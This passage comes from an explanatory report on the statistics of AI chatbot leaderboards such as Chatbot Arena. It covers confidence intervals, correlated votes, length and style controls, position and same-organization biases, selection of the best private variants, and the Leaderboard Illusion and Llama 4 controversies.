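The simplest way to get simultaneous coverage is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to about 3.85 for intervals around 427 ratings, and to about 5 for intervals around all 90,951 differences between pairs of ratings.

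Chiang and colleagues used a joint region for all the ratings, based on the chi-square distribution. With 50 models, this region allows each rating to vary by about 8.1 standard errors either way, compared with only 3.3 under a Bonferroni correction. They recognized that the region was conservative and reported uncorrected intervals alongside it.

Arena-Rank's intervals use a multiplier of 1.96 with no correction for multiple comparisons, so 95% confidence isn't guaranteed for all the rank spreads calculated from them together. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021) shows that even a valid range for one model's rank requires slightly wider intervals for all the other models. Arena's overlap rule partly makes up for this because it is stricter than a test of the difference. For equally precise ratings, it is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons,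 which is too strict for a single pair and too lenient for a long leaderboard.

For P, Q and R the two faults cancel out. Testing each difference separately, with independent errors, would distinguish all three models, since each 15-point gap just exceeds the required 14.1. Correcting for three comparisons raises the requirement to 17.3, so the test no longer distinguishes P from Q or Q from R. The possible ranks are then the same as Arena's.

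A better method builds the ranks from simultaneous intervals for the differences between ratings. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as settled only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. To find one model's possible ranks, it needs only the intervals comparing that model with each of the others, which can be narrower than intervals for every pair. For a cutoff such as the top ten, *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses similar intervals to sort models into those certainly inside it, those certainly outside it, and those that can't be placed without more votes.

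### Repeated voters and prompts

All these intervals can be too narrow if the votes aren't independent. Suppose 14 people cast the 70 decisive votes, five each, and 8 always chose A while the other 6 always chose B. The total is still 40 to 30, but there are only 14 independent opinions. The standard error is then √(1/8 + 1/6) in log-odds, or 94 points instead of 42.

Real voters are less consistent. If ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person on the same pair of models, and each person casts m votes, the standard error grows by a factor of

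√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five votes per person and a correlation of 0.2, the 42 points become 56. A few very active voters can make this factor large even when the average number of votes per person is low, and Chatbot Arena's early average was fewer than three. Suppose 990 people vote once and ten people vote 171 times each. The average is 2.7 votes per person, but m in the formula is the average over votes, not people, which is 109. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error is then about 2.5 times as large as the usual formula gives. The effect on a real arena is smaller if each person's votes are spread over many pairs.

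Resampling by voter corrects for this. The bootstrap draws people instead of single votes, and includes all of a person's votes each time it draws that person. In the example with 14 people, the results then vary as much as 14 opinions should. The equivalent version of the sandwich formula adds up each person's y − p values and then squares the sum, so consistent leanings accumulate while unrelated errors mostly cancel.

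Kovuru and Jannu use this version for their proposed arena. It needs many judges, and they publish no interval unless there are more judges than ratings to estimate. In their example of 211 votes on five agents, three judges would be too few, however many votes each cast.

Few leaderboards take this step. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, resamples individual votes 1,000 times and acknowledges that this can't account for users who vote more than once. It also resamples whole weeks, but this only tests for changes over time. LMArena's published example for Arena-Rank uses a table with no voter column, so its intervals assume that every vote is independent.

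Repeated prompts cause the same problem. If 500 people paste in the same riddle, their votes mostly measure how two models handle that riddle. Arena limits the number of votes it keeps for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. In its video arenas, several people used to be able to vote on the same pair of clips, so one clip that happened to turn out well could affect many votes. Resampling by prompt would account for this, much as Mazeika and colleagues resampled whole freelance projects.

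### Removing a handful of votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes need to be deleted to change the top model. Its method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' ratings, deletes the votes with the largest effect, and refits the ratings to check the result. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes (0.00348 percent) changed the top model.

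The two models that swapped places were both preview versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, one of them had lost to a much weaker model. Such an upset lowers the loser's rating nearly twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model, because the Bradley-Terry model gave it a very low probability.

Random deletion had far less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the votes, about 575, the top model stayed in place in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1 percent, it stayed in 97 percent. Removing a random 1 percent of votes shifts a rating difference by about a tenth of its standard error, so for the top model to keep its place 77 percent of the time, its lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. The result at 0.1 percent implies a similar lead, about 0.06. An interval for the difference would already have shown that the votes couldn't separate the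 two models.

Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ranks based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place. Deleting 29 votes, or 0.05 percent of the total, changed the set of models in first place. That is still few, but this change is easy to make because one model's interval only has to cross the edge of another's. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model has to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlap. Across the paper's datasets, this took on average about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of the ratings.

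An interval describes how much the ratings would vary if the arena collected a new random sample, while the deletion test shows whether the result from this sample depends on a few votes. The test doesn't assume that the votes are independent, and it identifies the influential ones so that someone can check them for errors or spam. Deleting them just because they are surprising would bias the ratings, since weaker models sometimes give better answers.

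If deleting a small percentage of votes would change a ranking, that doesn't prove the ranking is unreliable. Suppose two models meet a million times and one wins 501,000 votes. Its lead is two standard errors, usually enough for statistical significance, yet deleting 0.2 percent of the votes would reverse it. With more votes, a lead can be statistically significant even if deleting a still smaller share would reverse it. The lead in this example is only 0.7 rating points, and its small size is a better reason to ignore it than the deletion test is.

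The test also doesn't give the probability that the wrong model is ranked first, and it doesn't show that an outsider could change the ranking, since an outsider can't delete other people's votes. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 votes to overturn the leader in a set of 3,355 expert votes. They suggested that this ranking was much harder to overturn because the judges were experts and the questions were carefully chosen. A wider gap between the top two models could also explain it. When they removed all the votes involving the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, overturning the leader took 38 deletions instead of 2.

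A ranking can be unstable even if a search finds no small set of votes whose deletion changes it, because votes that matter little individually can have a large effect together. Huang and colleagues had shown that deleting two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top model, but the method of Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions on the same votes.

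## Length, style and position effects, and how they are removed

A confidence interval covers only errors due to chance. If voters consistently favor longer answers, more votes will measure that preference more precisely without removing it from the ratings.

Longer answers win much more often than shorter ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes Showdown, a leaderboard based on comparisons in Scale's chat application. Answers there that were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20 percent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. On MedArena, Wu and colleagues found that the answers clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the ones they rejected.

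These figures don't show that length itself wins votes, because better models may also write longer answers. Style control tries to separate the effect of length from that of model quality by adding measured features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry regression.

### The style-control formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, a research group, ran at the time. The formula is

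log-odds that A beats B = u_A − u_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length (in tokens), headers, bold text and lists. For each feature,

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across all comparisons. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An extra 20 tokens gives 0.33 before rescaling if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500.

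The regression estimates the style coefficients (γ) and the ratings (u) together. LMSYS reported these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The length coefficient of 0.249 equals 43 rating points. Between two equally rated models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56 percent of the time. The three formatting features together add up to only 13 points. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

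### Changes in rank in August 2024

Several models could share a rank on the leaderboard at the time. These are some of the overall ranks before and after style control:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
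| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Grok-2 mini fell from 5th to 13th. LMSYS also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it moved only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, although length has the larger coefficient. A model's correction for a feature depends on both the feature's coefficient and how much the model's answers differ from its opponents' on that feature.

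### A model that wins 60 percent of its votes

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 decisive votes against B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that one answer is always twice as long as the other, and that A usually writes the longer one:

| Longer answer | Votes | A's wins | A's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 75 | 48 | 64% | 0.575 |
| B's | 25 | 12 | 48% | −0.080 |
| All votes | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.405 |

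Without a length term, A leads by 70 points. With a length term, the log-odds in the first row equal A's lead plus the length effect, and those in the second row equal A's lead minus the length effect. A's lead is therefore half the sum of the two log-odds, which is 0.248 or 43 points, and the length effect is half their difference, which is 0.328 or 57 points. If the answers were equally long, A would win about 56 percent of votes instead of 60. The standard error of A's lead rises from 35 to 41 points because we now estimate two numbers from the same votes.

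The correction depends on the 25 votes in which A wrote the shorter answer. If A's answer had been longer all 100 times, the regression couldn't separate A's strength from the effect of length using this pair's votes alone. A 70-point lead with no length effect would fit the votes as well as no lead with a 70-point length effect. The regression would have to estimate the length effect from votes on other pairs of models. If that estimate were also 57 points, A's lead would shrink to less than 14 points.

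### Leaderboards that use style control

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its web development, image and video leaderboards have only one version. Showdown controls for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat moves from second to first. *RSI Arena* reports style-controlled ratings next to the ordinary ones.

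Benchmarks with AI judges use similar corrections. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a model of an AI judge's preferences, then predicts what they would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard-v2 has an optional length term in its Bradley-Terry fit, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this option to check its own results.

The length correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This is sometimes good evidence for correcting an AI judge, but it doesn't justify correcting human votes. That ranking predates style control, so the correction brought the AI judge closer to ratings that still reflected voters' own preference for length.

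### When style is part of quality

Style control measures the causal effect of style only if style is not part of quality and no unmeasured feature affects both an answer's style and the vote. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

The regression handles one version of this problem. If a model always writes long, excellent answers, its rating can still reflect their quality, because the length coefficient comes from differences between answers by the same models. But some of a model's answers may be longer than others because they contain more useful information. In the example above, some of A's 48 wins may have come from longer answers that covered a point B missed. The length term would then remove part of a lead that A deserved.

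Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that they may read a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models with extended thinking are slower because they do more work before answering, and in Showdown's comparisons extended thinking helped on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone drops the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, which may partly penalize the model for better reasoning.

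*What Wins a Vote?* shows how much the choice of features matters. The study fitted 13 features of presentation to 127,092 French votes from Compar:IA. The estimated increases in the odds of winning, per standard deviation, included:

- 8 percent for length
- 11 percent for bold text
- 17 percent for varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 tokens

These coefficients aren't comparable with LMSYS's, because the study standardized the raw difference between two answers instead of the relative difference. Varied vocabulary is arguably part of writing well, so a leaderboard that controls for it may be penalizing good writing.

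Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th, even though the ratings before and after correlated at 0.985. Ratings near the top are close together, so models there can change rank a lot even when the correlation across all 116 models is high. Controlling for the full set of features moved 36 models by at least ten ranks, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. MedArena's ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, but its leading model fell to third.

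The evidence so far doesn't show that style control makes ratings agree better with tests that have right answers, as it should if it isolated ability. *What Wins a Vote?* compared its rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected ones measured capability better. In *RSI Arena*, the human ratings of ten models correlated with their benchmark results at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it, though ten models are too few to detect a modest improvement.

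A style-controlled rating is best read as an estimate of which model people would choose if the answers looked alike. That is useful to a company that will apply its own formatting. The ordinary rating may be more useful to someone who will read the answers with the model's own formatting, so it makes sense to publish both, as the Compar:IA study recommends.

A more direct solution is to change the answers before people vote. SciArena strips out most formatting, and its length coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena's voters were less biased by length, but the coefficient would also be smaller if SciArena's answers varied less in length, because it measures the effect per standard deviation.

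LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. A trial could isolate the effect of formatting by showing the same words with and without bold type. Length would be harder to test, because an answer can't become much longer without changing its content.

### Different prompts reward different styles

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, found that extra length helped less on prompts that asked for a fact. The length coefficient was 0.156 for those prompts and 0.334 overall. Using the overall coefficient for every prompt would subtract 58 rating points for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, when only 27 are justified on factual prompts. A model that does well on factual questions with fairly long answers would therefore lose too many points, while the correction would be too small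 for some other kinds of prompt.

Arena announced in August 2025 that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. It made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. No reversal had appeared in its changelog by late October 2026.

Search answers also contain citations, which the original four terms leave out. *Search Arena* estimated a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations, so users tended to prefer answers with more of them. Adding a citation term would raise the same question as before, because citations can both help readers check an answer and make it look more reliable.

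Separate coefficients for each kind of prompt would reduce the problem, but each estimate would be based on fewer votes. LMArena (2025) calculated style coefficients by category in its data from April to July 2025 and found that the coefficients were fairly stable over time. This supports pooling votes from different months, but not from different kinds of prompt.

### Position and earlier turns

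The same regression can correct for an answer's position on the screen. An extra constant in the formula represents any advantage or disadvantage of appearing on the left. *DIAL* (2026) traces this extension of the Bradley-Terry model to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

People generally show little position bias when they compare AI answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI judges in several languages, repeated a random 10 percent of comparisons with the answers swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90 percent of the time. On SciArena, the answer labelled B won 50.8 percent of decisive votes, a small imbalance that would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

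In the Compar:IA data, the answer labelled A won 49.94 percent of decisive votes. This is weaker evidence about position effects, because *What Wins a Vote?* notes that the dataset has a balanced construction. If that means its compilers reshuffled the labels, we can learn little from the figure about whether voters favoured the left or right side of the screen.

Random placement removes most of the effect of position bias on ratings, because each model gets the favored side about half the time. If the left-hand answer always had a 50-point advantage, a true 100-point lead would still be measured as about 98 points.

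When Arena began counting votes from comparisons inside direct chats in May 2026, it found two biases in them. Voters favored the left-hand answer, and they favored models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each to its text, vision, search and document ratings. A simple way to write the new model is

log-odds that the left model wins = u_left − u_right + style terms + α × D + δ × S

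D is 1 for a comparison inside a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if only the left-hand model shares an organization with the earlier turns, −1 if only the right-hand model does, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates α and δ from the votes. Arena's changelog doesn't give their sizes or explain the left-hand advantage. The advantage may arise because these users had not asked for a comparison and some clicked the first answer to get on with their conversation.

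The same-organization effect is more serious because random placement doesn't cancel it. Suppose the effect is worth 50 points. A company whose models wrote the earlier turns in 40 percent of direct chats would gain about 20 points on average in these comparisons, while a company with 10 percent would gain about 5. Popularity in direct chat would raise a company's ratings even if its models were no better.

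LMArena had seen signs of this effect in 2025. On its website, the winning answer from one comparison becomes part of the conversation that the next two models receive. Gemini models did worse in later comparisons than in first ones, but their results fell less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

Part of the same-organization effect may be a real preference. People who choose to chat with Claude may like how Claude writes, and a model may be better at continuing a conversation in its own style. Removing the effect makes sense for a leaderboard meant for all users, but it also removes a benefit that a loyal user would get.

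The same difficulty arises in every Showdown comparison, because one of the two models is the one the user was already talking to. Scale AI includes a term in its ratings for which model that was and another for left-right position, even in the version without style control.

### Do votes track correctness?

The most systematic comparison of preferences with correctness used AI judges, not people. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers. Five AI judges compared pairs of answers, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned their preferences into a ranking. Remeli and Hardt compared this ranking with one based on the share of questions each model answered correctly.

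The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was above 0.79 on every benchmark, so about 90 percent or more of the model pairs were in the same order in both. Correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers made little difference.

In about 60 percent of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so judges couldn't choose by correctness and relied on superficial cues. Repetitive text, for example, lowered how often they preferred an answer from 81 to 29 percent, but had no such effect when only one answer was correct. A ranking based on the comparisons without a correctness difference still had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy. One plausible reason is that stronger models also write clearer answers when both models are right.

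These results show that pairwise preferences can recover an accuracy ranking when judges can often recognize the right answer. Arena voters may not be able to, and many of their prompts have no right answer. Evidence from human judges is more mixed.

Expert voters do fairly well. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 133 votes from SciArena's wider community and judged 9 percent of them wrong and another 17 percent debatable. SciArena's voters also distinguished good citations from bad ones, with a coefficient of 0.155 for citations that supported the answer and −0.154 for those that were irrelevant or contradicted it.

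In *Search Arena*, a citation helped an answer with general users almost as much when the linked page had nothing to do with the claim (coefficient 0.27) as when it supported the claim (0.29). Contradicting citations had no clear effect. An AI model classified the citations in about 800 conversations, so some labels may be wrong, but the contrast with SciArena suggests that many users didn't open the links. This is some of the best evidence that unsupported claims can win human votes by looking well sourced.

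Voters may also prefer an answer for reasons other than accuracy. Of the 153 MedArena votes that came with an explanation, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. Clinicians may still care most about accuracy, since it can't decide a vote when both answers are accurate. In *PARIKSHA*, human judges chose a winner in 53 percent of comparisons where both answers contained invented information, while an AI judge did so in 87 percent. Each of those choices raises the rating of a model that made something up, although one false answer can be better than another.

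An enthusiastic tone is also associated with winning. In 2025, Arena had an AI model classify the tone of chatbots' answers, then compared how often each tone won human votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, the same win rate as a 100-point rating lead, and beat negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

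Arena then added tone and the number of emojis to its style controls. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customized that Llama version to appeal to human voters.

Controlling for tone is not enough to measure flattery, because a cheerful answer can be correct, and an answer that politely confirms a user's false belief may have exactly the same tone, length and formatting as one that corrects it. Measuring flattery would require an experiment that shows people the same answer with and without praise, or that pairs an answer agreeing with a user's error with one that corrects it.

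## How the choice of models, opponents and voters shifts ratings

Ratings can mislead if they are based on a skewed selection of votes, even when the rating model treats ties sensibly, corrects for response length and gives accurate uncertainty intervals. Companies decide which version of a model to publish, the arena decides which models face each other, and the voters are whoever chooses to take part.

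### Publishing the best of several variants

Arena lets companies test unreleased variants of a model under codenames, see each variant's rating, and publish only one. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants. Each gets about 1,900 votes against evenly matched opponents, which gives its measured rating a standard error of 8 points. By luck, some will score above their true rating and some below, and the company will pick one that scored above.

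If Φ(x) is the chance that one variant's rating is less than x standard errors too high, the chance that this is true of all ten is Φ(x)^10. That equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which on the normal curve means x = 1.50. Half the time, then, the best variant looks more than 12 points better than it is. The average overstatement is also about 12 points. In general,

average overstatement = standard error × average largest of k draws from a standard normal curve

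| Equally good variants | Average largest draw | Overstatement, 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Published estimates are close to these. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points, which would fall to 11 if 36 percent of votes were ties or "both are bad", because those votes count as half-wins, which vary less than wins and losses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projects 10 points for 27 variants with 3,464 votes each, the median vote count at launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), which made private testing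 controversial, gives 18 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain.

A gain of 10 points sounds small, but it is more than the 7 points between Arena's top two text models in November 2026.

The overstatement shrinks if voting continues after release, because the company didn't use the new votes to choose the winner. If the ten variants had 1,900 votes each and the winner then collects another 1,900, pooling its old and new votes cuts the overstatement from 12 points to 6, and dropping the old votes removes it.

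Selection also raises the lead that a company's model needs to be credible. With a standard error of 8 points for each model, a lead of 19 points over a fixed competitor is normally significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the leading model is the best of ten variants, the threshold is about 28 points. Outsiders rarely know how many variants there were, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer significant.

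How much testing more variants raises the chance of a lucky high score depends on how similar the variants are. On a benchmark with fixed questions, sibling models tend to get the same questions right, so testing more of them raises that chance less than testing unrelated models would. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen tried, 27 similar variants required the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Similarity probably makes less difference on an arena, where each variant meets different prompts and voters. Yang and Chen also audited another leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark scores. Of 394 leads between neighboring models, 391 were too small to be significant even before any correction for hidden variants.

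### Luck or a better model?

Real variants differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant has 3,000 votes, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of ten will score about 32 points above the average variant. True differences account for 20² / 21², or 91 percent, of the variance in measured ratings, so about 29 of those 32 points are a real advantage and the other 3 are luck.

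Much of the argument between Arena and its critics comes from confusing these two parts. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and described the whole gain as bias. Their paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the critics had chosen. It added that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

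Arena is right about the arithmetic. More votes remove the luck, and the selected model is one that Arena's voters do prefer. Someone choosing a chatbot benefits from that selection, as long as the company releases the variant it tested. The rating is a less fair measure of which company builds better models, because a company that tests ten variants will look about 29 points stronger than an equally skilled one that submits a typical variant untested.

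Willison made a different objection. If companies can test dozens of models and hide all but the winner, Arena encourages them to build for the test, and the public never learns how the others did. Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This doesn't answer the objection, because the company can decide which model to release after seeing the scores.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

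*The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) draws on data from 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena. To find unreleased models, the team also visited Arena about 150 times a day from January to March 2025. They asked each model who had trained it and recorded 5,864 battles. Asking this disqualifies the vote, so the visits shouldn't have affected the ratings.

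"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 64 unreleased models to ten developers. On the main text arena, Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Meta had another 16 on the vision arena. The paper found none from academic labs and concluded that only a few favored companies knew they could test many variants. These counts rely on the models' own responses about who developed them, and 14 more models never named a developer. Meta's total was probably higher than usual because the period included the run-up to Llama 4.

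Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. These points weaken the charge of favoritism, but they don't show that smaller developers knew about the option or could afford to train 27 variants.

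The second charge was that the arena distributed data unevenly. The critics estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4 percent of all the arena's data and Google's 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. Sampling was very uneven on some days. One unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers recorded on January 31, 2025, while the most frequently shown model from Reka, a startup, never appeared in more than 3.3 percent of a day's battles.

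Arena replied that open models made up 40.9 percent of its battles, not the 8.8 percent that the critics had reported for "open source" models. The critics' 8.8 percent covered only models with fully open licenses. They counted open-weight models such as Llama separately, at 29.7 percent, and the two shares add up to 38.5 percent, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena explained the uneven sampling by saying that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of these models.

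Uneven sampling affects the ratings less than the critics suggest, because Arena reweights the votes. But reweighting doesn't change which companies receive the prompts. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends it, and it receives more if it also tests private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

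### Training on Arena's data

To find out what those prompts are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Equivalent rating gap | MMLU score |
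|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 205 points behind Llama | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 51 points behind | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | level | 65.9% |

The paper reports a relative gain of 112 percent, or about 200 rating points, which is far more than selecting for luck could add. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result establishes nothing certain about the real leaderboard. That objection is fair, though the prompts do come from Arena users.

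Another weakness of the experiment is that MMLU doesn't test whether a model writes helpful answers. Because MMLU scores stayed flat, the critics suspected that the model had learned to do well on Arena without getting better in general. But Arena conversations may be better training material for a chatbot than the mixture they replaced, in which case the model would also have improved for users outside Arena. A third test, with chat prompts from another source, could have distinguished between these explanations.

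Repeated prompts are a more direct reason to worry, because a company with last month's prompts already has some of the prompts that will be used to test its models this month. Among 197,217 single-message prompts that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, an average of 20 percent a month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January.

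### Llama 4

Willison recorded that Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 when it launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The rating belonged to what Meta's head of generative AI called "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model for human preference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules at the time didn't specifically forbid this. The model's name on Arena included the word "Experimental", but Meta hadn't told readers that the score was for a different model from the one they could download.

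Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The main problem with Llama 4's rating was that Meta attached one model's rating to a different model. People often cite Llama 4 as the prime example of picking the best of 27 variants, but with 3,000 votes per variant, luck would have added only about 13 points.

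### What Arena's later rules fix

Arena has changed its rules since then. The table compares the main charges with its policy of April 30, 2026.

| Charge | Current rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores include the luck of selection | A score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has enough fresh votes | The policy doesn't say how many are enough |
| The tested model may differ from the released one | For early releases on Arena, the developer must confirm in writing that they are identical, and Arena removes the score if they aren't | Very little |
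| A model may vanish after its launch | It must stay available for at least 30 days | Developers can change or withdraw it later |
| Arena retires models silently | A public list names every retired model | Old votes still come from old prompts |
| Developers hide weak variants | None: they may test several and withdraw any of them | The number of variants and their scores stay private |
| Large developers collect more data | At least 20 percent of battles involve only public models | Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models |

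Arena took some time to adopt the first rule. It originally promised to require 2,000 fresh votes whenever a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" tag it introduced in September 2025 is better because it covers every model tested anonymously, but Arena didn't attach a required number of fresh votes to it. In the example of ten variants with 1,900 votes each, 2,000 fresh votes would still leave about 6 of the 12 points if Arena kept the old votes in the fit. Arena could instead use only fresh votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes from July 1 onward, though it didn't explain why.

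The rules deal well with a repeat of Llama 4 and reasonably well with luck, but they don't address the charge that Willison thought most important. *The Leaderboard Illusion* asked Arena to cap the number of variants and publish all their scores, and Arena has done neither. Publishing just the number of variants would be a simple first step, since readers could then use a table like the one above to look up how much a score might be overstated.

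### Retired models and changing prompts

Arena's ratings combine votes from different years, and the prompts people submit change over time. Suppose a model called Old left the arena before a model called New arrived, a third model, Steady, was compared with both, and no votes were ties. Old is good at code. In 2024, 80 percent of prompts asked for writing and 20 percent for code, and by 2026 the shares had reversed.

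| Prompts | Old's win rate against Steady | New's win rate against Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40% | 50% |
| Code | 70% | 60% |
| 2024 mix | 46% | 52% |
| 2026 mix | 64% | 58% |

All of Old's votes date from 2024, so its win rate is 46 percent and its rating is 28 points below Steady's. New's votes date from 2026, so its win rate is 58 percent and its rating is 56 points above Steady's. The leaderboard therefore puts New 84 points ahead of Old.

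That figure is wrong for both years. New would lead by 42 points on the 2024 mix, and Old would lead by 44 on the 2026 mix. Giving rare pairs more weight can't help, because no vote between Old and Steady comes from 2026. Fitting separate ratings for code and writing would help, and would show Old 77 points ahead on code. Arena does this for some kinds of prompt in its category leaderboards.

Singh and colleagues made the same point with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others. They chose extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90 percent of the time on the first task and 20 percent on the second, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

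Arena's prompts have changed. By the critics' count, the share in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1 percent to nearly 16 percent by December 2024. Arena also changed the mix itself in May 2026, when it began counting votes from converted direct chats, which it noted had longer and harder prompts and more code.

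Many models have missed such changes. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had few or no new battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Counting both listed and unlisted retirements, 80 percent of proprietary models were out of use, compared with 88 percent of open-weight models and 89 percent of open-source ones.

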